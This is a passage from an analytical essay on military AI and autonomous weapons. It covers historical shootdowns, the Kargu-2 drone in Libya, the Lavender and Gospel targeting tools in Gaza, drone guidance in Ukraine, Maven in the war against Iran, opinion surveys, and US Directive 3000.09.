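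No one faced discipline over the Vincennes. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that negligence had not caused the mistakes and that Iran bore much of the responsibility. When he approved the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he also had an administrative censure withdrawn. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The official outcome of the Vincennes case was similar, although a captain had given the order to fire.

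### From old weapons to new ones

In all three shootdowns, people had minutes at most to decide, and they were using equipment in conditions it was not mainly designed for. The US Navy developed Aegis mainly to protect fleets against massed Soviet missiles, then sent it to the narrow Persian Gulf, where airliners flew overhead. The division of work was also unclear. Headquarters and the Patriot batteries understood "ready" differently, and Rogers relied on spoken reports that contradicted his ship's own data. Hawley observes that the Patriot's designers left operators the tasks the software could not do, without checking whether people could do them.

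Inquiries can explain how an accident happened, but because they begin with a failure, they are a poor guide to how often to expect one. Whether an accident is investigated also depends on who died. Britain could press for answers about its airmen, and the loss of an airliner with 290 people on board was impossible to ignore, but the death of a villager whom a drone mistakes for a fighter may never be investigated. The armed forces in these cases investigated themselves, and the Defense Science Board's full report is still classified.

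Newer weapons may avoid these particular errors. The Patriot matched flight paths against fixed criteria, and a system with cameras and better identification equipment might well have recognised a Tornado. But when such a system fails, the cause may be harder to find. Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but software that learns from examples has no such list. Even with the Patriot, the board often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

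The findings about people are probably the most applicable to newer systems, because operators' attention has not improved along with the software. Hawley reported in 2017 that, despite changes to training and procedures, tests of Patriot upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

Mines are a weaker guide to most new weapons. A drone that hunts armoured vehicles for an hour distinguishes targets far better than a pressure plate does, and it has a time limit. Mines are more comparable to weapons that attack anything with the shape and warmth of a person, or that wait in place for days. A drone that crashes without exploding also becomes unexploded ordnance that somebody could step on.

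## Reports from wars since 2020

Official investigators could explain the loss of the Tornado and of Flight 655. For information about newer weapons, the public mostly depends on journalists, unnamed soldiers, campaigners, arms companies and armies. These sources often disagree about whether a person or a machine chose the target. Reports from Libya and Ukraine concern drones that may have attacked on their own. In Gaza and Iran, the main dispute is about decision-support systems, whose proposals a person was supposed to check.

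### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 several news outlets reported that a drone might have hunted people without human control for the first time. Their source was the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. In March 2020, forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli launched an offensive against the army of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

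This does not establish that a machine chose and killed anyone. The word "or" leaves open which attacks were made by ordinary piloted drones. The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but did not say that any particular attack took place without a link to an operator, or name anyone killed by a Kargu-2. A few lines later, it used the phrase "significant casualties" to describe the loss of Pantsir air-defence systems. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC, reprints an article from The Verge that mistakenly applied the phrase to Haftar's troops.

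The panel based its account of the campaign partly on confidential military sources and social media commentary, which outsiders cannot check. The offensive also used heavy guns and rocket launchers. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer whom The Verge interviewed, thought this made it even harder to attribute casualties to one weapon. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn read the panel as strongly implying that the drones had used machine learning to attack, but he pointed out that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". If so, wreckage and video cannot show whether a drone attacked autonomously, and investigators would need its records or an honest account from its operator.

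Turkey denies the allegation. Unnamed military sources confirmed in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times. They said that the drones steered themselves only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive also described "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence procurement chief İsmail Demir denied the claim but said that Turkey could field such a capability. All these sources have an interest in the answer. STM also advertised a mode in which the drone attacks without a link to its operator, which supports the allegation despite the company's denial.

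The war in Libya may have involved an autonomous weapon regardless of how the Kargu-2 was used, because the panel listed the Israeli Harpy among the arms that reached the government's side. The Harpy searches for radars, whereas the Kargu-2 can use its camera to select people. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu considers the argument over the first death misguided. He thinks a commander could lawfully use such a drone where no civilians are present. But Haftar's men were retreating, and some may have been wounded or trying to surrender. Nasu argues that knowingly sending a weapon that can't recognise such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a war crime. This objection applies whether or not a Kargu-2 killed anyone in Libya.

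### How Lavender and the Gospel produced targets

Hamas-led groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel then bombed Gaza so intensively that its prepared list of targets ran low. Two people familiar with the campaign told the Washington Post (republished in the NZ Herald) that the military refilled the list with an AI tool called Habsora, or "the Gospel". The tool searches satellite images, intercepted messages and social networks for signs such as disturbed farmland above a buried rocket launcher, and recommends structures to attack. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target list.

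The Israeli military announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

Lavender rates people. Human Rights Watch (2024) reconstructed its probable method, partly from a talk in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. It seems to work like this:

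1. Engineers give the software surveillance records of people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group.
2. They add records of the general population, whose status nobody has checked.
3. The software looks for features that the suspects share. These may include being in a chat group with a suspected militant, or often changing phones or addresses.
4. It scores other people by how closely they resemble the suspects.
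5. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

The features in the third step are weak evidence in a war, because bombing makes civilians change addresses too. The second step is also a problem because, without a group of people known to be civilians, engineers cannot easily measure how many civilians score highly. Human Rights Watch adds that a suspicion score can reverse the legal presumption that people are civilians.

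The best-known figures come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. McKernan and Davies (2024) published the testimony in the Guardian, in *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets*. Four of the six said that the AI system Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. An extract in Longreads (2024) includes the claim that the army knew the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024) repeated both figures but said it could not verify them. The many news reports about Lavender that April therefore relied largely on the same six officers.

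If the 10% is a share of the people Lavender flagged, 3,700 of the 37,000 names on its list were wrong. A seller might prefer to give the error as a share of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, which is fewer than two people in every thousand. Neither figure is a count of deaths, because being on the list did not by itself mean that a person was attacked.

Whether a name counts as an error also depends on the definition of a militant. One officer said that the length of the list changed with "where you set the bar", and that under a broader definition the machine listed police officers and civil defence workers. Those names would then count as correct, although the law normally protects such people as civilians.

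The Israeli military said in a statement to the Guardian, published on the IDF website, that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk, or with the three people who described Lavender's scores to the Post. The claim that a high score was not enough for an attack may well describe the official rules, but Abraham's sources say that practice was different.

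### How carefully officers checked

One of those sources said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", and called himself a stamp of approval. According to the +972 account, officers mostly used those seconds to make sure the target was male.

The Post's later investigation reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took much longer, between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Kahn and colleagues cite this reporting when they call the claim that vetting took seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had decided to accept.

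But the Post's sources also described much weaker checks. The military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was a man. The two investigations therefore disagree less than Kahn and colleagues imply. Both contain testimony that some officers checked almost nothing, and neither shows how often this happened.

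If officers spent only 20 seconds on each name, someone had decided that 20 seconds were enough, because a shortage of staff does not explain checks that short. 100 analysts would need about 231 eight-hour days to review 37,000 names for five hours each, so nobody can have examined the whole list that thoroughly in the early weeks. But at three minutes per name, the same analysts would finish in less than three days.

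The change from two confirmations to one probably matters more than the minutes, because a second, independent confirmation can remove most of the false matches. The source who defended the change told the Post that halving the intelligence work was acceptable in a war, but that "they sometimes cut all the work".

The military can locate the wrong person even when it has the right name. It also used a tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", that alerted operators when a targeted man entered a particular place, often his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool with this function was in use. The tool tracks mobile phones, which people in a war may replace or exchange. Human Rights Watch says phone location alone is too imprecise for a strike.

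### Who decided how many civilians could die

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an air strike on a low-ranking militant. For strikes on the most senior commanders, the limit was reportedly above 100. The officers said they usually attacked junior suspects at home with unguided bombs, which destroyed the house and killed everyone in it.

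The New York Times reported similar limits. According to Airwars' summary of its report, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the military changed its policy within hours of the Hamas attack to allow strikes on relatively junior members that could harm up to 20 civilians. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to Country News, so this finding draws on many more sources than six officers. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that in 2014 the military had accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant.

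The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law. It had earlier told the Guardian that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually and does not attack if that harm would be excessive. A fixed limit for each rank is compatible with this only if commanders treated the limit as a maximum and still considered whether a lower number of deaths would be excessive. Several experts in the law of war told the Guardian that the reported ratios alarmed them.

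People set these limits, which could do far more harm than Lavender's mistakes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on men the software has flagged, ten of them wrongly, and each strike kills 20 bystanders, the most the rules allow. The strikes kill 2,010 civilians: 2,000 bystanders and the ten misidentified men. Perfect software would have prevented ten strikes and 210 of those deaths, whereas a limit of one bystander per strike would have prevented at least 1,900. Real strikes often killed fewer than the maximum, so these figures are not an estimate for Gaza. But they show why the much-discussed 10% error rate may not have been the main danger to civilians.

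Software can still raise the death toll by supplying more targets and by undercounting the civilians near them. Some of the Post's sources argued that automation made the higher limits possible because it could quickly generate large numbers of junior suspects. The military estimates how many civilians are in an area partly from phone signals, but Human Rights Watch points out that many Gazans could not charge their phones after Israel cut the electricity supply. If the software counts only phones that are switched on, a commander who respects a limit of 20 can kill 60 people. Human Rights Watch also found what appeared to be operational data in the code of an Israeli evacuation website, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census.

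One officer who used Lavender trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, because everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October. The officer said: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This resembles Arkin's hope that machines, which feel no anger, would replace angry soldiers. But another source thought that the policy on civilian casualties "had an element of revenge". Choosing targets without anger does little for civilians if anger has already influenced how many of them the policy allows to be killed.

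Renic and Schwarz predicted that such systems would make killing easier to begin and harder to question, and the testimony is consistent with this. But it doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the Hamas attack, because officers working from paper files might also have accepted weaker evidence and more deaths that month.

### Ukraine and terminal guidance

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides jam radio links, and pilots who steer explosive drones by camera often lose the picture just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear. Software on the drone then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves hit their targets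 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones under manual control.

A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon if it attacks only the vehicle that the pilot marked. At 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 18 seconds to fly the last 500 metres. Nobody can stop the attack in that time if the link has failed, and the software may lose the vehicle and follow something that passes in front of it. But the pilot has seen the target and its surroundings, unlike the officer in the first section, whose drone searches a hundred square kilometres for an hour.

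A drone that uses a camera and a computer to finish an attack on a target its pilot marked may need only different software to recognise a class of vehicle and choose its own target. An intermediate version might look for a similar truck after losing the one the pilot marked, and would then be selecting a target itself. All these drones may look identical from the ground.

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks on targets they had found themselves. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both sources had an interest in making these claims, since Saker sells drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Neither identified anyone killed in such an attack.

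The news agency AFP reported in November, in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use, but that analysts said Russia had deployed them in Ukraine. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of Ukraine's defence and a source of tactical advantage. "Autonomous" can mean several things here, including a drone that only navigates or completes its attack without a pilot. Ukraine also has decision-support systems, such as Delta and Kropyva, which combine information from battlefield sensors and make recommendations. Kahn and colleagues list these separately from weapons.

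A week after the AFP report, the Associated Press gave a similar assessment in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News. Activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had reached conflict zones "in some select instances" but had not been widely deployed. Campaigners for a treaty have an incentive to publicise such cases, so their statement that the drones are still uncommon is fairly credible. But a drone that can strike independently may have been under a pilot's control when it struck, the same uncertainty as in Libya.

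### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is an American decision-support system that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. Information reached senior commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days it had once taken.

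Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day. If 20 people split the reviews and each worked eight hours, they would have less than ten minutes per target, even with no other work. Central Command may have had far more reviewers, so the pace alone does not show that anyone approved targets carelessly. Systems that move information faster could even give commanders more time to think, if they use the time saved for longer reviews rather than more attacks. Kahn and colleagues write that such systems were a key part of how the United States hit thousands of targets in a short period.

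Civilians reportedly died in the American strikes, and Jungherr and colleagues note that these reports reinforced concerns about algorithms in targeting. None of these accounts links a particular death to a recommendation from Maven. To establish a link, an investigator would need to know what the software recommended, what evidence the officer saw, and whether the attack would have gone ahead without the software.

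Suppose a bomb destroys a clinic in a building that soldiers left years ago. The ruins would look the same from outside whichever of three errors was responsible. Software may have mistaken ambulances in satellite images for military trucks, and so contributed to the deaths. Someone may have failed to update an old record, which could also happen with a paper map, although a faster system gives people less opportunity to notice the mistake. Or the bomb may have missed a legitimate target next door.

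AFP's analysts also said that the United States had deployed autonomous weapons against Iran, a separate allegation from the use of Maven. The AFP report did not identify the weapons or describe a strike in which one of them chose its target.

### Nothing to compare the results with

The Israeli military answered criticism of its AI tools by telling the Post that, if anything, they "have minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. If this is true, Gaza is evidence that such tools can prevent harm. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims about the systems without access to them. The military's own claim is no easier to test. Many of the critics are anonymous because describing Israeli military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, and Human Rights Watch could not document when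 or where the tools were used.

A count of the dead does not show the effect of software either. By the end of 2024, Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 deaths without separating fighters from civilians, and Israel disputed the ministry's data. Even a perfect count would combine the effects of software with those of large bombs, crowded buildings and looser rules. Comparing the war with the one in 2014 has the same problem, because the permitted number of civilian deaths changed along with the technology.

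A fairer comparison would be between targets that came from software and targets that came from analysts working without it, using strikes from the same weeks, with the same bombs and the same limits on civilian deaths. But former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a person or an algorithm had produced a finding. One of them doubted that even the person who wrote a report would always have known. Individual analysts could open a recommendation and see the data behind it, so the records for such a comparison may exist. Commanders, however, were approving attacks without the information needed to learn which method made more mistakes.

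The public record also leaves out cancelled attacks. If software warns that a family has entered a building and an officer cancels the strike, journalists have no damage to photograph. Suppose a system prompts officers to cancel 30 of 100 planned strikes, and 20 of the remaining 70 kill civilians. Reporters could find those 20 strikes but would have no way of knowing about the 30 cancellations. An army that wants credit for the cancelled strikes could publish them, with the reasons and evidence. It would also have to publish how often its officers rejected targets the software recommended. A rate close to zero would support the sources who called themselves rubber stamps.

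## Surveys of what the public and soldiers accept

The Martens clause, included in several treaties since 1899, gives critics of autonomous weapons a legal reason to care what the public thinks. Under the version in the first Additional Protocol, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2018), established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that the opinions of the public and of governments reveal these dictates, and that most people in several surveys have opposed autonomous weapons.

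Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested this claim with an American survey in 2013. She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that 55% of respondents opposed the weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel among them. She also sorted the reasons 500 people had written down, and suggested that the opponents' answers may express conscience as well as opinion. She acknowledged that the diplomats who wrote of public conscience probably meant world opinion, which an American survey cannot measure.

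Opponents of a ban reply that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard, as Good Authority reports. A majority can also be wrong. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of using atomic bombs on Japanese cities, but few people today would treat that figure as evidence that the bombings were right.

Surveys can show how many people share a moral intuition and what makes them give it up, but not whether the intuition is correct. They are most relevant to Sparrow's suggestion that the disrespect in killing by machine is largely a matter of convention.

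### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

The most detailed recent survey is by Jungherr and colleagues. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. A thousand each lived in the United States, China and Taiwan, and the rest lived in Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each group the AI does progressively more by itself.

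| Use of AI | Nine-country average | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
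| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

People in every country rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. Answers varied widely, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, so averages near the midpoint don't mean that most people were indifferent. Overall support varied much more within countries than between them, with differences between countries accounting for only about 5% of the variation.

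The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, with average agreement ranging from 5.5 in China to 6.2 in Germany on another seven-point scale. Someone who agreed that strongly would be expected to rate the autonomous system at about 2, but the average rating was 4.5.

The wording is probably part of the explanation. The survey described an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units". Some people may have pictured a gun shooting down missiles, to which the principle about life and death hardly applies. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people's moral objections would have mattered more if the question had described an offensive weapon.

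Some people also declined to rate the uses, often because they felt unable to judge. Those with stronger moral objections were more likely to rate none of them, but this can explain only part of the gap. In the United States, about 150 fewer people rated the autonomous system than answered the question about life and death. If 150 more people had rated it 1, the American average would have fallen only from 4.3 to about 3.8.

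### Why do people who fear AI support its military use?

Opinions about AI in general predicted support for military AI better than opinions about killing by machine did. With other attitudes, age, sex and education held constant, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher supported the six uses an average of 0.45 points more. People who were one point more willing to use military force supported them 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons barely predicted support for the six uses together, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system.

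Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI, such as mass unemployment or a threat to humanity, were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. The researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The pattern also held for the fully autonomous lethal system alone.

As one explanation, Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may not want their country to be without it if its enemies have it. Another is that some people see AI as powerful, and so rate both its benefits and its risks highly.

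Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, and agreement with any statement about AI's risks counted as a high number. This would also help explain another result the researchers did not expect, that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

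### How the question changes the answer

Campaigners have relied mainly on older polls that show less support for the weapons. Ipsos conducted one in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reported that 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, while half of respondents in India were in favour. A similar poll in January 2017 had found 56% opposed. Opposition was again 61% in a poll of 28 countries around the start of 2021, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

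The polls do not show that the public changed its mind between 2021 and 2026. The older polls asked whether people supported or opposed "lethal" weapons in general, while the newer one asked how appropriate a particular defence system was. The newer survey also covered a different set of countries, which did not include Turkey or India.

Results differ again when pollsters ask about a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that, across ten European countries, almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for a treaty prohibiting the weapons. In a March 2026 poll commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), about three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

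Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, polled Americans on developing "AI-enabled weapons", a much broader class than autonomous weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% were opposed and 39% in favour. Opinion shifted towards development when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on such weapons.

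These answers can be consistent. A person may prefer a world where nobody has autonomous weapons, but want their own army to have them if its enemies do. A treaty would appeal to that person because it would bind the enemy too. They would look like an opponent of the weapons in a poll that asks only about a ban, and like a supporter in one that mentions a Chinese programme.

Horowitz (2016), replying to Carpenter, argued that almost any question about these weapons influences the answer through its framing, and that polls can record dislike of weapons in general as dislike of autonomy. Someone who opposes all air strikes, for example, will also oppose air strikes by machines. His own experiments found that opposition weakened considerably when an autonomous weapon was more useful militarily than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised his method as a way to measure public conscience. They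 were partly measuring different things, since a plain question records people's first reaction and a scenario tests whether they keep it when given a reason to change their minds.

### Objections to the machine and objections to its mistakes

Two-thirds of the opponents in the 2018 Ipsos poll were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", according to Amnesty International USA. That is about 40% of everyone asked. More than half of them were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable, so evidently many opponents had more than one objection. The poll did not test whether those who chose the moral objection would keep it if the weapons killed fewer civilians.

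Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, distinguish how firmly people oppose autonomous weapons from why they oppose them. Opposition may be a moral conviction or merely a preference, and it may rest on the nature of the weapon or on its expected results. Someone may be morally convinced that autonomous weapons are wrong because they will kill civilians, but that conviction gives no reason to oppose a machine that proves safer than a soldier. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some views depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

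In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) measured how much results matter. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Participants chose between a drone whose human pilot would select the target and one whose software would.

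Without information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read data on how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. The reported odds ratios imply that about 13% of these participants chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, about 60% when its risk was slightly lower, and about 65% when its risk was much lower. The difference between the last two shares was not statistically significant.

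So most of the initial opposition disappeared once people believed that the machine was even slightly safer for civilians. Roughly a third still chose the human pilot after reading that the pilot was much more likely to misidentify civilians. This is a rough estimate of how many people object on principle, and it may be too high because some participants may not have noticed or believed the figures. In the earlier example of Leila and Omar, people who object on principle would send the careless soldier.

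A separate group of 300 Americans, who received no figures, estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who expect a machine to make more mistakes have a good reason to reject it, even if they don't object to killing by machine as such.

Concerns about responsibility and dignity had less influence. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. Yet in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, most people thought blame would be harder to assign when a machine chose the target. Of those respondents, 41% thought being killed by the software was less ethical than being killed by the pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Heyns could reply that people may recognise a wrong without calling it a violation of dignity, but the result makes it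 hard to claim that most people already share the dignity argument as philosophers state it.

*Algorithmic Aversion* also describes a follow-up survey, with questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. People with stronger concerns of this kind were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. The link was not statistically significant among those who had read that the drone was safer for civilians.

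Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentification had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

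These experiments give participants a believable comparison of machine and human errors, which real voters lack. No army has published one. If an army merely asserted that its drones were safer, it might persuade many people, but they would change their minds again if the claim proved false. The American participants were also deciding what risk Nigerian villagers should face, and Jungherr and colleagues surveyed nobody in an active war zone. People who live where the weapons would be used might answer differently, perhaps because they care more about accuracy than about who makes the decision.

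### What officers say they would trust

Officers may have to rely on these weapons and answer for the results, so they have reasons for caution that the public lacks. In October 2023, the US Army officer Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train senior commanders. He used a conjoint experiment, in which participants rate random combinations of features, such as a system's purpose and degree of human control. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature matters to them.

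In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports that officers put more trust in AI that helps to make strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control, and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues that found broadly similar considerations among senior British officers.

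The American sample was small. Lushenko writes in a Modern War Institute article about trust in AI-enhanced weapons that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and that they do not represent the US military. Each officer rated nine scenarios, which produced more than 800 ratings. That is enough to compare the features, but it is much weaker evidence about officers in general than ratings from 800 separate people would be.

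Lushenko thinks his results contradict the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers say they would trust some machines more than others. But an officer who prefers human control in a questionnaire may still accept a wrong recommendation with ten seconds to decide. The West Point aircraft test is better evidence of whether soldiers defer to machines because cadets had to act on the advice.

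Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer who distrusts a weapon might watch it closely and keep it away from civilians. But an officer who approves it because superiors expect approval, or because someone else has certified it, may not know when it fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that this officer lacks meaningful control, even though a human has approved the attack.

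## What governments, courts and AI companies have decided

Officers who approve an autonomous weapon depend on decisions others have already made. Governments write the rules for testing and using these weapons, diplomats argue over international limits, and AI companies choose which military uses of their products to allow. These decisions show what limits people with real responsibility have chosen, but not whether those limits are right. Governments that are building autonomous weapons have an interest in weak rules, and governments without any give up little by supporting a ban, so their reasons matter more than the number of states on each side.

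### The American rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the source of the American definition in the first section, also sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. People often misread it as requiring someone to approve each attack.

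American officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment also does not require manual control. The officer in the first section exercises judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the drone, although software picks the vehicle. The officer must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

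According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately left the standard vague. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a drone circling a town leaves time to look again. But the directive sets no minimum level of human oversight even for the drone. One official could require a person to watch it throughout, another could require no one to, and both could call their choice appropriate.

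The directive is more specific about testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask the operator for more input. If machine learning changes how it operates, testers must test it again. They would have to show that the officer's drone stays inside its square, stops after an hour and copes with decoys. The directive also requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, which Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set.

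Weapons covered by the senior review need approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and all three officials must approve it. Some weapons are exempt, including cyber weapons and supervised guns that defend ships and bases against missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

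Outsiders can't tell how strict this review is. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created it, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest version of the directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. The waiver is a serious weakness because commanders are most likely to want one during a war, when a badly tested weapon would soon be near civilians. Congress now requires notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States approves and deploys.

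In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The relevant clause calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It doesn't mention human judgment, though it also requires the update to follow the memorandum's general policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input.

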